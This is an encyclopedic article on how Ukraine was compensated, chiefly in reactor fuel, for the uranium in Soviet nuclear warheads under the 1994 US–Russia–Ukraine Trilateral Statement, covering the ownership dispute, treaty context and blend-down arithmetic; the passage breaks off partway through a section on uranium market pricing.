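# Compensation for warhead uranium under the 1994 US–Russia–Ukraine Trilateral Statement

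## Soviet warheads in Ukraine and the uranium inside them

The Trilateral Statement is a political declaration on the Soviet nuclear warheads left in Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. Presidents Bill Clinton of the United States, Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine signed it in Moscow on 14 January 1994. In the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) and its public annex, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia agreed to pay for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In confidential letters exchanged at the signing, Russia also promised compensation for the smaller battlefield warheads that had left Ukraine in 1992, which it later provided by writing off energy debt. The United States advanced Russia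 $60 million against future purchases of Russian uranium and promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. For the United States, the deal ended an arsenal built to strike its territory and removed the main obstacle to a large arms reduction treaty. Ukraine also received security assurances, which the United States, Russia and Britain formally gave in Budapest that December.

### The arsenal

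At the end of 1991 only Russia and the United States had more nuclear weapons on their soil than Ukraine. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) is the fullest account of the negotiations in English by a participant. Steven Pifer worked on the talks as a US diplomat in 1993 and 1994. He lists 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos, of which 46 were modern Ukrainian-built SS-24s with ten warheads each and 130 were older Russian-built SS-19s with six each. Two air bases held 44 strategic bombers (19 Tu-160s and 25 Tu-95s), each able to carry six to twelve nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

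Warheads for missiles and bombers of this range are called strategic. Most sources put the number in Ukraine at about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Pifer reports that a participant in a closed workshop of former negotiators in Moscow in 2008 gave more exact figures of 1,272 warheads for the intercontinental missiles and 672 for the cruise missiles, or 1,944 in all. The intercontinental missiles in their silos could carry only 1,240 warheads. The other 32 may have been spares, since Ukraine kept spare missile warheads in storage bunkers.

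Estimates of the tactical (short-range or battlefield) warheads vary far more. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky 1995) reports that Kravchuk spoke of 2,200 in February 1992. Pifer follows a White House fact sheet of June 1996 and gives 2,500. *Ukraine Special Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), allows for as many as 3,000, and *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, gives 2,650 to 4,200. Even official American figures are imprecise. Clinton's *Statement on Arms Reduction Agreements With Russia and Ukraine* (1996) gives "more than 4,000" strategic and tactical warheads together, which would leave a little over 2,100 tactical ones.

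Timing may explain part of the gap between the two counts of tactical warheads. Soviet forces had begun moving these weapons to Russia before the Soviet Union dissolved, so a count for the summer of 1991 would be higher than one for December. Russia had the last of them by May 1992, before anyone had agreed to pay for them. Ukraine later demanded compensation for their uranium too, and a claim based on 4,200 warheads would be nearly twice as large as one based on 2,200.

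### From warhead to reactor fuel

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in most reactors and in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. A plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones over many stages. The industry measures and sells this effort in separative work units (SWU).

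Material with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and anything at or above that level is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Power reactors like Ukraine's use fuel enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%.

A retired warhead's uranium retains all the separative work that went into it, and an operator can recover that value by blending the uranium down. This means mixing HEU with uranium of much lower enrichment until the mixture reaches reactor grade. Blending needs no centrifuges, and nobody can make a bomb from the product without enriching it again. If the diluent is natural uranium, one tonne of HEU at 93% makes roughly 32 tonnes at 3.6%. Skootsky records these enrichment levels for the HEU purchase agreement of February 1993, which gave warhead uranium a large commercial buyer. Under the agreement, Russia was to turn 500 tonnes of weapons uranium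 into reactor fuel for sale to the United States over 20 years.

Before a power station can use blended uranium, a factory has to convert it to an oxide, press the oxide into pellets and seal the pellets in long metal tubes called fuel rods. A fuel assembly is a ready-to-load bundle of these rods whose shape and dimensions must match a particular reactor design. Because each step costs money, the formula that Russia and Ukraine worked out in 1993 subtracted the cost of conversion and manufacture from the fuel that Ukraine would receive.

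The uranium was worth a good deal on the world market, but Ukraine had no practical way to recover it without Russian help. It had no enrichment plants or fuel-assembly factory, and in January 1992 Kravchuk said that the only specialised centre for destroying nuclear missiles in the former Soviet Union was in the Urals, in Russia. Russia, in turn, could not get the strategic warheads peacefully without Ukrainian consent.

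Some of the warheads also contained plutonium, which the agreement left out because, as Pifer notes, it had no legal commercial value. Chemistry explains much of the difference between plutonium and uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element, so once they are mixed, only an enrichment plant can separate them. Plutonium has no plentiful, harmless isotope to dilute it. Reactors can burn it mixed with uranium, but chemical processing can separate the two elements again, so anyone selling weapons plutonium would be selling material for a bomb. In February 1992, a Russian atomic energy official estimated that dismantling Soviet warheads would yield about 100 tonnes of plutonium and 400 to 500 tonnes of HEU.

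### Ukraine's position in 1992 and 1993

The economy of newly independent Ukraine was in what Pifer calls "virtual free-fall". The country bought its natural gas from Russia but could not pay for all of it, and by August 1993 it owed $1.5 to 2 billion. Its total energy debt may have been larger, since a month later, at a summit in the Crimean resort of Massandra, Russia offered to write off $2.5 billion in energy debts in exchange for Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet.

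Russia sometimes reduced the flow of gas to Ukraine, but it had to be careful because more than 80% of the gas it sold to western and central Europe went through Ukrainian pipelines. The dependence was more one-sided for nuclear fuel, since Ukraine's power reactors were of Soviet design and ran on fuel assemblies from Russia. The annex of January 1994 committed Russia and the United States to promoting an inspection agreement that would allow "unimpeded export" of those assemblies to Ukraine. Payment in fuel therefore gave Ukraine something it would otherwise have had to buy from Russia with money it was short of.

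Kyiv also saw energy as a security matter. American sources said in January 1993 that Ukraine had turned down a first offer of security guarantees and wanted Russia to promise not to use economic coercion or cut off energy supplies.

Few in the Ukrainian government expected to keep the weapons for good. The Rada, Ukraine's parliament, had declared in July 1990 that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, a decision that owed much to the Chornobyl reactor disaster four years earlier. But there was resistance to giving the weapons up without compensation. Serhiy Holovaty, a member of the Rada's foreign affairs commission, said in January 1992 that Russia had burned Ukraine so badly in financial matters that Ukraine would not lightly part with any more assets, "at least without something in return".

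Kravchuk's successor as president, Leonid Kuchma, gave a more formal version after the last warheads had gone. In a statement circulated in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication of 7 June 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission of Ukraine* (1996), he said that Ukrainians had sacrificed their own well-being for the Soviet arms race and had therefore seen the weapons mainly as an asset that should make up for part of the damage. Kuchma was speaking with hindsight, and his account leaves out the Rada deputies who wanted the weapons as a deterrent against Russia, but it agrees with what Holovaty was saying four years earlier.

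### The treaties

Three agreements set the terms on which Ukraine could bargain. The oldest, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), entered into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections of its nuclear industry. Some Ukrainian politicians wanted their country to count as a temporary nuclear power until it had finished disarming, but Russian officials held that the NPT left no room for such a status, as Pifer explains in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). That made the question of who owned the warheads much more awkward than an ordinary property dispute.

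Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 strategic missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, to be reached in stages over seven years. In 1990 each had deployed more than 2,200 launchers and bombers and more than 10,000 warheads. The treaty required the elimination of launchers and bombers, but it had no provisions on what would happen to the warheads removed from them or who would get the uranium, so the governments had to settle that separately.

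After December 1991 the Soviet strategic forces covered by START I were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made all four countries parties to the treaty in the Soviet Union's place. It also obliged all but Russia to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter to Bush, Kravchuk promised that Ukraine would eliminate all the nuclear weapons on its territory within the seven-year period set by START I.

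Russia's parliament ratified START I in November 1992 on the condition that the treaty would not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the NPT. In January 1993, Bush and Yeltsin signed the follow-on treaty, START II, which would cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads but could not enter into force before START I did. By early 1993, Ukraine could therefore hold up both treaties simply by not acting. Given its economic condition, it probably would not have had so much of Washington's attention otherwise.

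### Kyiv's four questions

Pifer summarizes the Ukrainian position as four questions. What would protect Ukraine's sovereignty and borders once the weapons were gone? How would it receive the value of the uranium in the warheads? Who would pay the high cost of destroying the missiles, silos and bombers? How, where and under what conditions would the elimination take place?

The second and third questions are easy to confuse because both concern money. Compensation is payment for the value of what Ukraine surrendered, while assistance covers the cost of surrendering it. If the United States paid to blow up a silo, for example, Ukraine avoided that expense but received nothing for its uranium. Compensation came from Russia, and assistance came mostly from the United States.

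Records from the time support this scheme fairly well, although it is tidy and a retired diplomat drew it up long after the event. In January 1993 Boris Tarasyuk, who chaired Ukraine's national disarmament committee, named security guarantees, help with dismantling and compensation for the weapons as the conditions for ratifying START I. The fourth question had come up earlier, in March 1992, when Kravchuk halted the withdrawal of tactical weapons, saying that Ukraine had no adequate assurance that Russia would destroy them. Shipments resumed only after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling.

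Ukraine pressed its demands unusually hard. The chairman of the Belarusian parliament said in January 1993 that Belarus, which had 81 single-warhead missiles, wanted no special benefits for giving them up. Belarus still opened talks with Russia about payment for the uranium, and the Trilateral Statement recognised the principle of compensation for Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Ukraine.

### Chronology, December 1991 to June 1996

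The dates up to the end of 1993 are mainly from Skootsky and the later ones mainly from Pifer.

- **8 December 1991:** The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare the Soviet Union at an end.
- **30 December 1991:** In Minsk, the former Soviet republics agree that tactical weapons in Ukraine will be gone by July 1992 and strategic ones by the end of 1994.
- **5 May 1992:** The last tactical warheads leave Ukraine for Russia.
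- **23 May 1992:** The five START I states sign the Lisbon Protocol.
- **18 February 1993:** The United States and Russia conclude the HEU purchase agreement.
- **3 September 1993:** Yeltsin and Kravchuk reach a bilateral deal at Massandra, exchanging warheads for reactor fuel. It collapses within weeks.
- **18 November 1993:** The Rada ratifies START I with conditions that Washington and Moscow reject, among them payment for the tactical warheads.
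- **14 January 1994:** Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk sign the Trilateral Statement and annex.
- **3 February 1994:** The Rada ratifies START I again, this time without the conditions.
- **March and April 1994:** Ukraine ships the first 60 warheads under the deal and begins to receive Russian fuel.
- **5 December 1994:** In Budapest, Ukraine joins the NPT, START I enters into force and Ukraine receives its security assurances.
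- **1 June 1996:** Kuchma announces that the removal is complete. The last two trains had left the day before. Yeltsin's statement, which Lavrov (1996), in *Letter dated 10 June 1996 from the Permanent Representative*, passed to the United Nations, puts completion on 2 June.

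## Who owned the warheads and who owned their value

Russian and Ukrainian delegations first met to negotiate over the warheads in January 1993 and got stuck almost at once on who owned them. Six months later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, still gave the lack of a joint position on ownership as the main reason for the delay (*Minister A.M. Zlenko to Prime Minister of Ukraine K.D. Kuchma*, 1993).

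Owning a warhead could mean at least four things. Legal title is the right to decide what happens to it, including whether to keep or sell it. Physical custody means guarding it, and the power to launch it depends on codes and orders. A right to its economic value is a claim to what the uranium would fetch once removed and blended down. Neither Ukraine nor Russia had all four. Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads, Moscow held the launch codes, and both governments claimed title. Washington thought Ukraine should get the value of the uranium whoever held the title.

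### Custody and the power to launch

In December 1991, at meetings in Alma-Ata and Minsk, the leaders of the former Soviet republics agreed to keep the nuclear weapons under unified control. The Russian president would decide on their use in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that followed the Soviet Union, would control the weapons in Ukraine until they were dismantled. The scheme soon broke down. In April 1992 Ukraine's defence ministry began to assert "administrative control" over the strategic forces on its territory. Members of those forces could swear loyalty to Ukraine, resign or go to Russia.

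American officials continued to assume that Russian troops guarded the bunkers where Ukraine kept its spare missile warheads and the warheads for its bombers until the autumn of 1993, when Ukrainian officials told them that the only Russian forces in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet, which had nothing to do with these weapons. The historian Mariana Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Moscow had kept the three central storage sites. She withdrew this in her exchange with Pifer and colleagues, citing a former missile division commander who says the sites were transferred to Ukraine in 1992. She also says that the senior missile commanders took the Ukrainian oath only in February 1994, which Pifer could not reconcile with what he had heard. The Russians do not seem to have worried much about the Ukrainian guards, many of whom they knew from Soviet service, but Pifer reports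 that the Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

Only the Russian president had the briefcase and codes that could authorise a strike, so Kravchuk could not have ordered one. He asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil, but they could not make one work. Instead, he shared a spoken code with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine, who was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk could perhaps have prevented a launch this way, but Budjeryn calls it a procedural veto because it depended on the general's loyalty.

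The bombers may have been an exception. Their crews had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, as had the units in charge of more than 600 of their warheads. Yuri Dubinin, Russia's chief negotiator, writes in his memoir *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* (2018) that the chief of the Russian general staff thought this gave Ukraine the capability to use nuclear weapons. American officials heard many such warnings from Moscow and tended to discount them. Budjeryn said in an interview with Pankieiev, *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*, that Ukraine gave up a nuclear option rather than a working deterrent.

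Ukraine's custody of the warheads does not establish who owned them, since a warehouse keeper can hold goods without owning them. Custody did give Ukraine bargaining power, because nobody could move the strategic warheads without its soldiers' cooperation.

### Ukraine's argument

Ukraine's delegation was led by Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister and a Rada deputy from the nationalist party Rukh. At the opening session in Irpin, near Kyiv, Kostenko (1993), in *Speech by the Head of Delegation of Ukraine Y. I. Kostenko*, claimed for Ukraine all the property of the Soviet armed forces on its territory at independence. That included the physical components of the strategic warheads, and of the tactical ones that had already gone to Russia. Set out in steps, the Ukrainian case was roughly this:

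1. Ukraine was a successor state to the Soviet Union.
2. A successor owns the Soviet state property on its territory.
3. The warheads, or at least their components, were such property.
4. An owner who gives up property is due its value.

Russia answered the claim of succession by saying that it was the only recognised successor and therefore owned all the weapons, according to *On a comprehensive solution for a wide range of issues* (1993), a report by Ukraine's Foreign Ministry on the first two rounds of talks. Russia had some support for this, since the other republics had backed its taking over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and Gorbachev had handed the launch codes to Yeltsin. But Yeltsin had joined in declaring on 8 December 1991 that the Soviet Union no longer existed as a subject of international law, which is hard to reconcile with Russia being the same state under a new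 name. The Lisbon Protocol also treated all four countries with strategic weapons as successors for the purposes of START I. A former Ukrainian official told Pifer that the protocol remains the only legal document in which Moscow accepted Ukraine's claim to successor status.

The warheads were one of many Soviet assets that the republics had to divide. Russia proposed to take on all the Soviet Union's foreign debts in exchange for all its assets abroad, including gold and embassies. Ukraine opposed this more than any other republic did. Since it had contested Russia's claim to the embassies, it was unlikely to give up its own claim to the uranium.

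Ukraine had a weaker case that succession made it the owner of the strategic weapons on its territory. It did keep the Soviet tanks, artillery and many of the aircraft there. But in December 1991 the republics had set the strategic forces apart by placing them under joint command, so Russia could argue that the ordinary rule for army property did not apply. Kostenko replied that Ukraine had delegated only the right to use the weapons. The Foreign Ministry added that Ukraine had not renounced ownership of the components in any document. The wording of the December agreements gave them some support, because it covered command, use and dismantling but not property. However, neither government was well placed to invoke those agreements, since Ukraine had taken the forces into its own army and Russia, by 1993, wanted them under its jurisdiction.

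Critics of the Ukrainian claim often argue that having something on one's territory is different from owning it. *Ukraine, The Budapest Memorandum And The Question Of Nuclear "Inheritance"* compares the warheads to a friend's coat left in one's house, and notes that Belgium and Türkiye host American nuclear weapons without owning them. But the United States still exists and still owns its bombs in Belgium, whereas the Soviet Union, which had owned the warheads, had dissolved, and Ukraine had been part of it. A better comparison would be a family dividing up an estate, where neither the heir who holds an item nor the eldest heir inherits it automatically.

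### What the law of state succession provided

In the exchange with Pifer, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets cites the Vienna Convention of 1978 as making Ukraine a legal successor with rights to the Soviet inheritance. However, that convention concerns treaties, and a separate 1983 convention covers state property, archives and debts.

Under the 1983 convention, when a state dissolves, its immovable property goes to the successor on whose territory it stands. Movable property connected with the old state's activity in respect of a successor's territory goes to that successor. The successors divide any other movable property in "equitable proportions". These rules apply only where the successors have not agreed otherwise.

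Ukraine's missile silos were plainly immovable, so they would have been Ukrainian. Warheads are movable, and those built to deter the United States protected the whole Soviet Union rather than Ukraine in particular, so the most natural reading puts them in the common pool. On that reading, Ukraine did not own the specific warheads on its soil and Russia did not own all of them, but each country was due a fair share of the total. Ukraine had about 18% of the Soviet population and, by Pifer's figures, around 15% of the warheads (some 4,500 out of 30,000), counting the tactical ones. An equitable share might therefore have been close to what was already on its soil, but the calculation would have had to include the tactical warheads, which Russia refused to discuss in early 1993.

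Russia joined neither convention, so neither bound it. Ukraine joined the 1978 convention in October 1992 and the 1983 one on 8 January 1993, less than three weeks before Kostenko's speech. Each convention needed fifteen parties to enter into force. The 1978 convention reached that number only in November 1996, after the last warheads had left Ukraine, and the 1983 convention has stayed well short of it. Ukraine could cite the conventions in arguments about fairness and possibly customary law, but it could not enforce them.

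### Components, weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Russia's most effective objection rested on the NPT and had little to do with inheritance. In Irpin, Dubinin replied to Kostenko that claiming ownership of nuclear weapons meant claiming the status of a nuclear power. He said Ukraine was free to do that, but Russia could not help. The NPT forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or to assist a non-nuclear state in acquiring them. In his view, if Russia acknowledged Ukraine's ownership, it would be helping a declared non-nuclear state become a nuclear one.

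In a memorandum to foreign embassies in December 1992, the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry claimed a right to "all components of nuclear warheads" and avoided the treaty's term, "nuclear weapons". Kostenko said that Ukraine neither controlled the warheads nor intended to. It wanted the material back after dismantling, at an enrichment too low for weapons. By March 1993 the ministry was arguing that the inherited weapons belonged to no state but that their components belonged to Ukraine. This distinction makes sense after dismantling, when the weapon no longer exists and only valuable metal remains. It is awkward before then, since owning every component of a weapon would seem to mean owning the weapon. Dubinin also noted that the components are just what one needs to make a nuclear device.

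The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of what weapons it owns. Ukraine could not meet that definition, and it could not join as a non-nuclear state while insisting that it owned nuclear weapons. Some of Ukraine's top leaders nevertheless supported the idea of a temporary nuclear power. Kuchma, then prime minister, said that Ukraine should confirm itself "temporarily as a nuclear state", and the defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, asked for a unique status for a country that temporarily had the weapons. Russia and the United States would not create such a category.

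Many Rada deputies agreed with Dubinin that owning the weapons would make Ukraine a nuclear state. He concluded that Ukraine could not own them, while the deputies concluded that it could not yet join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Kostenko's official brief, which separated the material from the weapon, was closer to the eventual settlement than either position.

### Whether the claim was about money

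An owner's right to be paid was the least controversial part of the case. Kostenko proposed that Ukraine pay Russia for the dismantling and get back the material as reactor fuel or the proceeds of selling it to other countries. In the same session, Dubinin offered fuel equal in value to the material, minus Russia's costs. He calls this a "peace dividend" in his memoir, *Diplomaticheskii Marafon* (2005), a term that allows for payment without treating Ukraine as the owner.

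Dubinin also reasoned that if Ukraine was claiming ownership only to justify payment, an agreement on payment would make the dispute "pointless", and that if Ukraine kept up the claim even then, it presumably wanted nuclear status. This was a sensible test, but Russia did not apply it fairly. According to the Foreign Ministry in March, Moscow would pay for the strategic warheads only if Kyiv first accepted that Russia owned them. Moscow considered the tactical warheads a closed subject, and it set the same condition for supplying the parts needed to keep the warheads safe.

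If the warheads were Russian, Russia could also claim jurisdiction over the forces that held them and the land where they were kept. The ministry listed compensation for both kinds of warhead and no Russian jurisdiction over forces or facilities in Ukraine as its two fundamental requirements. Zlenko warned in July that the Russian foreign ministry was already calling the warhead storage sites Russian property, and he feared unilateral action like that over the Black Sea Fleet. In *Security for Disarmament*, her introduction to these documents, Budjeryn (2018) concludes that ownership mattered to Kyiv as a basis for compensation and as a matter of principle. The worry about foreign bases suggests that the principle had practical consequences.

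### Missiles and bombers

Once the joint command had failed, Russia accepted that the missiles, silos and bombers, unlike the warheads, were in practice Ukrainian, though Ukraine would still have to eliminate them. American officials accepted this too and negotiated directly with Kyiv over the destruction of these systems. Nobody in Washington objected when Ukraine later transferred some of the bombers and missiles to Russia in return for debt relief.

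Russia treated both the SS-24s, built in Ukraine, and the SS-19s, built in Russia, as Ukrainian, but it did not treat the warheads on them the same way. The distinction is defensible under the NPT, which restricts nuclear explosives but does not stop a non-nuclear state from owning missiles or aircraft. Russia also had a financial reason. As Pifer observes, the arrangement spared it the cost of destroying the missiles and silos. That expense fell to Ukraine, while Russia claimed the warheads and their uranium. Ukraine still gained something, since Russia had tacitly admitted that Ukraine had inherited military property from the Soviet Union.

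### The Rada's resolutions of 1993

Deputies in the Rada claimed ownership of the weapons much more bluntly than Ukraine's diplomats did. In April 1993, 162 of the 450 deputies signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state. They argued that Ukraine could not be obliged to eliminate missiles, bombers and warheads that it did not own. This argument relied on START I, which treated Ukraine as responsible for carrying out the reductions. But a government can promise to remove something from its territory without owning it, as it might with an abandoned ship.

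On 2 July the Rada adopted a foreign policy doctrine by 226 votes to 15. In it, the Rada declared that Ukraine had become the owner of nuclear weapons "for historical reasons" and would not use them. Many in Moscow and Washington read this as close to a declaration of nuclear status. The ownership claim had support well beyond the nationalists, since 226 votes were a majority of the whole chamber.

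When the Rada ratified START I on 18 November, it asserted Ukraine's ownership of the weapons and made their elimination conditional on security guarantees and financial assistance. It also demanded compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads. Under another condition, the treaty obliged Ukraine to eliminate only 36% of its launchers and 42% of its warheads, apparently Ukraine's share of the total Soviet reduction. Based on the count of 1,944 strategic warheads, that would have left more than 1,100 outside the obligation, although Kravchuk had promised in writing to eliminate them all.

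Documents show that the dispute began before the November resolution. Russia asserted title to all former Soviet nuclear weapons at a CIS summit in March 1992, where Ukraine rejected the claim. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry put its own claim in writing that December. Some later writers nevertheless date the dispute from the November resolution. *Ukraine, The Budapest Memorandum* dates Ukraine's first formal claim to the resolution and treats the claim as a last-minute attempt to raise the price.

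Washington and Moscow rejected the resolution, but a former Ukrainian diplomat told Pifer that it was a fair list of what Kyiv needed settled. Most of the items, including the money, were negotiable in some form, but ownership was not, because Russia would never have signed a text that granted it to Ukraine. The Rada dropped its conditions in February 1994, after the Trilateral Statement had dealt with the uranium without mentioning ownership.

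### The American way round

American officials leaned towards the Russian view of title, but they were less dogmatic about it. They found that the subject led only to unproductive argument, so they tried to keep it out of the talks. They firmly held that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the HEU in the warheads, regardless of who had title to them.

This would be odd in ordinary property law, where the right to a thing's value usually follows from owning it. It is easier to defend if the Soviet arsenal is seen as a joint investment. Ukrainians had helped pay for the enrichment, and the end of the Soviet Union was no obvious reason for Russia to keep the whole return. This reasoning is close to the 1983 convention's idea of equitable proportions, though American officials did not want to rely on theories of state succession. They had commercial leverage through the HEU purchase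 agreement, and soon after concluding it they told Moscow that carrying it out would require fair compensation for Ukraine.

The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* follows this approach in its wording, and neither it nor its annex says who owned the warheads. The presidents recognised the importance of paying Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan for "the value of the highly-enriched uranium" in the warheads "located on their territories". The payment is therefore for a material rather than a weapon, and "located" describes only where the warheads were, which nobody disputed. The warheads were to be "transferred" to Russia. "Returned" would have implied that they had been Russian all along, and "sold" or "ceded" that they were Ukrainian.

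Kazakhstan and Belarus had both accepted that the weapons on their territory were Russian property, according to the arms control specialist Pavel Podvig, cited in *Ukraine, The Budapest Memorandum*. The presidents still promised them compensation. Under the statement, then, a country could be due the value of the uranium even if it had conceded that the weapons were Russian. Russia had tried to impose that concession on Ukraine as a condition a year earlier.

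The same phrasing disadvantaged Kyiv on tactical warheads. By January 1994 these were no longer located on Ukrainian territory, so the public promise did not cover them, and Ukraine had to rely on the confidential letters. Otherwise each side kept its legal position. According to a record of the Moscow meeting (Clinton Library, 1994), one participant remarked that the parties had compromised but "did not surrender positions of principle", which was literally true of their positions on legal title.

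### The dispute in 2025

The presidents did not settle who owned the warheads, so the question is still disputed. On 25 March 2025 Richard Grenell, a special envoy of US President Donald Trump, wrote on X that "the nukes were Russia's and were leftovers" and that Ukraine had given them back. Pifer replied that Grenell was "flat wrong", the Kyiv Independent reported in *Trump's envoy draws criticism after saying nuclear arms in Ukraine were 'Russia's'*. Pifer wrote that the warheads were "ex-Soviet, not Russian" and that those in storage had been in sole Ukrainian custody. He added that the Soviet tanks, artillery and warplanes left in Ukraine had belonged to Kyiv, not Moscow.

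Grenell was repeating Russia's 1993 position as if it were settled fact. The United States never adopted that position in the Trilateral Statement, whose drafters avoided wording like "gave back". Pifer is right that the warheads were Soviet and that Moscow's status as the Soviet capital gave Russia no better claim to them. But his evidence about guards concerns custody, and the comparison with tanks leaves out the joint command and the NPT, so neither establishes that Ukraine had title. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said the weapons were as much Ukraine's as Russia's, which is the closest of the three views to what the 1983 convention would have provided.

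## What the uranium was worth

Once the three governments had set aside the question of who owned the uranium, they could discuss its value. Estimates have since ranged from a few hundred million dollars to $250 billion, mostly because people were pricing different things.

Fuel value is the price the uranium would bring as low-enriched uranium for power stations. Production cost is what the Soviet Union spent enriching the uranium and building the weapons. Military value is what the warheads were worth to a state that could keep and use them. Bargaining value is what other governments would give to get rid of the warheads, which may be unrelated to the value of the uranium in them.

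The deal compensated Ukraine only for the uranium's value as fuel, minus processing costs, and gave it nothing for the plutonium. Kostenko himself had asked for reactor fuel, which made these terms less of a defeat for Kyiv. Fuel value was also the only one of these measures with a market price.

The arsenal's military value was falling every year, while the uranium's value as fuel depended only on the market. Pifer reports that soon after independence, senior missile officers told Ukrainian officials that the warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years and that many would reach the end of it by the late 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no Soviet test data with which to judge their reliability. The uranium itself would last, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

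### How much fuel a kilogram of HEU makes

The uranium that dilutes HEU is called blendstock. The mass of the LEU equals the mass of the HEU plus the mass of the blendstock, and the uranium-235 in the LEU equals the uranium-235 in both ingredients. Together these two conditions give the blending formula:

LEU mass = HEU mass × (HEU enrichment − blendstock enrichment) ÷ (LEU enrichment − blendstock enrichment)

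Blending HEU at 90% with blendstock at 1.5% to make LEU at 4.4% gives a multiplier of 88.5 ÷ 2.9, so one kilogram of HEU makes about 30.5 kg of LEU. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, gives the same proportions in *Energy from Bombs* (2004), where 30 tonnes of HEU and 885 tonnes of blendstock make 915 tonnes of LEU, a year's deliveries to the United States at the full rate of the HEU purchase agreement.

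Blending the weapons uranium with natural uranium would be cheaper, but the product would not meet international fuel specifications. Uranium-234 is highly radioactive, and enrichment concentrates it along with uranium-235 because it is even lighter. Soviet weapons uranium also contained uranium-236, which forms in reactors and absorbs neutrons, because the Soviet Union had fed uranium from spent reactor fuel into its enrichment plants. To dilute both isotopes enough, Russia blended in depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment, which it had first enriched again to 1.5%.

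This made the blendstock expensive. Timbie puts the enrichment work in 885 tonnes of it at about 4 million SWU, nearly three-quarters of the roughly 5.5 million SWU contained in the 915 tonnes of finished LEU. Timbie calls blending an inefficient way to make LEU that makes economic sense only as a way to get rid of weapons material. A promise of the value of HEU "less conversion costs" therefore leaves much of the amount unsettled, because the blendstock can be the largest of those costs.

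### What the annex implies about each warhead

The annex to the January 14 Trilateral Statement gave Russia ten months to supply fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of LEU, and Ukraine the same ten months to hand over at least 200 missile warheads. For 200 warheads, that is 500 kg of LEU each. At 30.5 kg of LEU per kilogram of HEU, this corresponds to about 16 kg of HEU per warhead.

This is an inference. The public text gives no enrichment, formula or price, and the presidents described the delivery only as a way "to begin the process of compensation". The assumption of 4.4% does have some support. In July 1993 American officials gave Russia a draft agreement under which Ukraine could take payment in LEU of at least 4.4%, suitable for the VVER-1000, a Soviet-designed power reactor. The draft is among the papers attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Talbott-Mamedov Talks Highpoints*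 (1993). But reactors of this kind can run on weaker fuel, and the result is sensitive to the choice:

| HEU | Blendstock | LEU | LEU from 1 kg of HEU | HEU per warhead, if 500 kg of LEU is the full equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 59.0 kg | 8.5 kg |
| 90% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 42.1 kg | 11.9 kg |
| 90% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 30.5 kg | 16.4 kg |
| 90% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 25.3 kg | 19.8 kg |
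| 93% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 31.6 kg | 15.8 kg |
| 90% | 0.71% (natural) | 4.4% | 24.2 kg | 20.7 kg |

Raising the assumed enrichment of the fuel from 3% to 5% more than doubles the estimate of how much uranium each warhead held, while the enrichment assumed for the HEU hardly affects it.

The deduction for conversion and manufacturing costs would raise the figure. If those costs consumed a quarter of the fuel, the 500 kg would be what was left of about 667 kg, and each warhead would have held nearly 22 kg of HEU. But 200 warheads was a minimum, and if Ukraine had sent more for the same 100 tonnes, the amount per warhead would be lower. The negotiators may also have picked two round numbers to get shipments started and left the exact proportion for later. Sixteen kilograms is a reasonable central estimate for the calculations that follow, but it is not a disclosed figure for Soviet warheads.

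### How the market prices enriched uranium

A utility that needs LEU traditionally buys natural uranium from a mining company and pays another company to enrich it. The Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* explains that sellers of blended-down HEU price the LEU as if it had been made this way. The buyer therefore pays the current price for enrichment that was done in the Soviet era.

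The amount of each ingredient depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, known as tails. The usual assumption in these contracts was tails of 0.3%. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, so one kilogram of LEU at 4.4% requires

(4.4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) = 9.98 kg of natural uranium,

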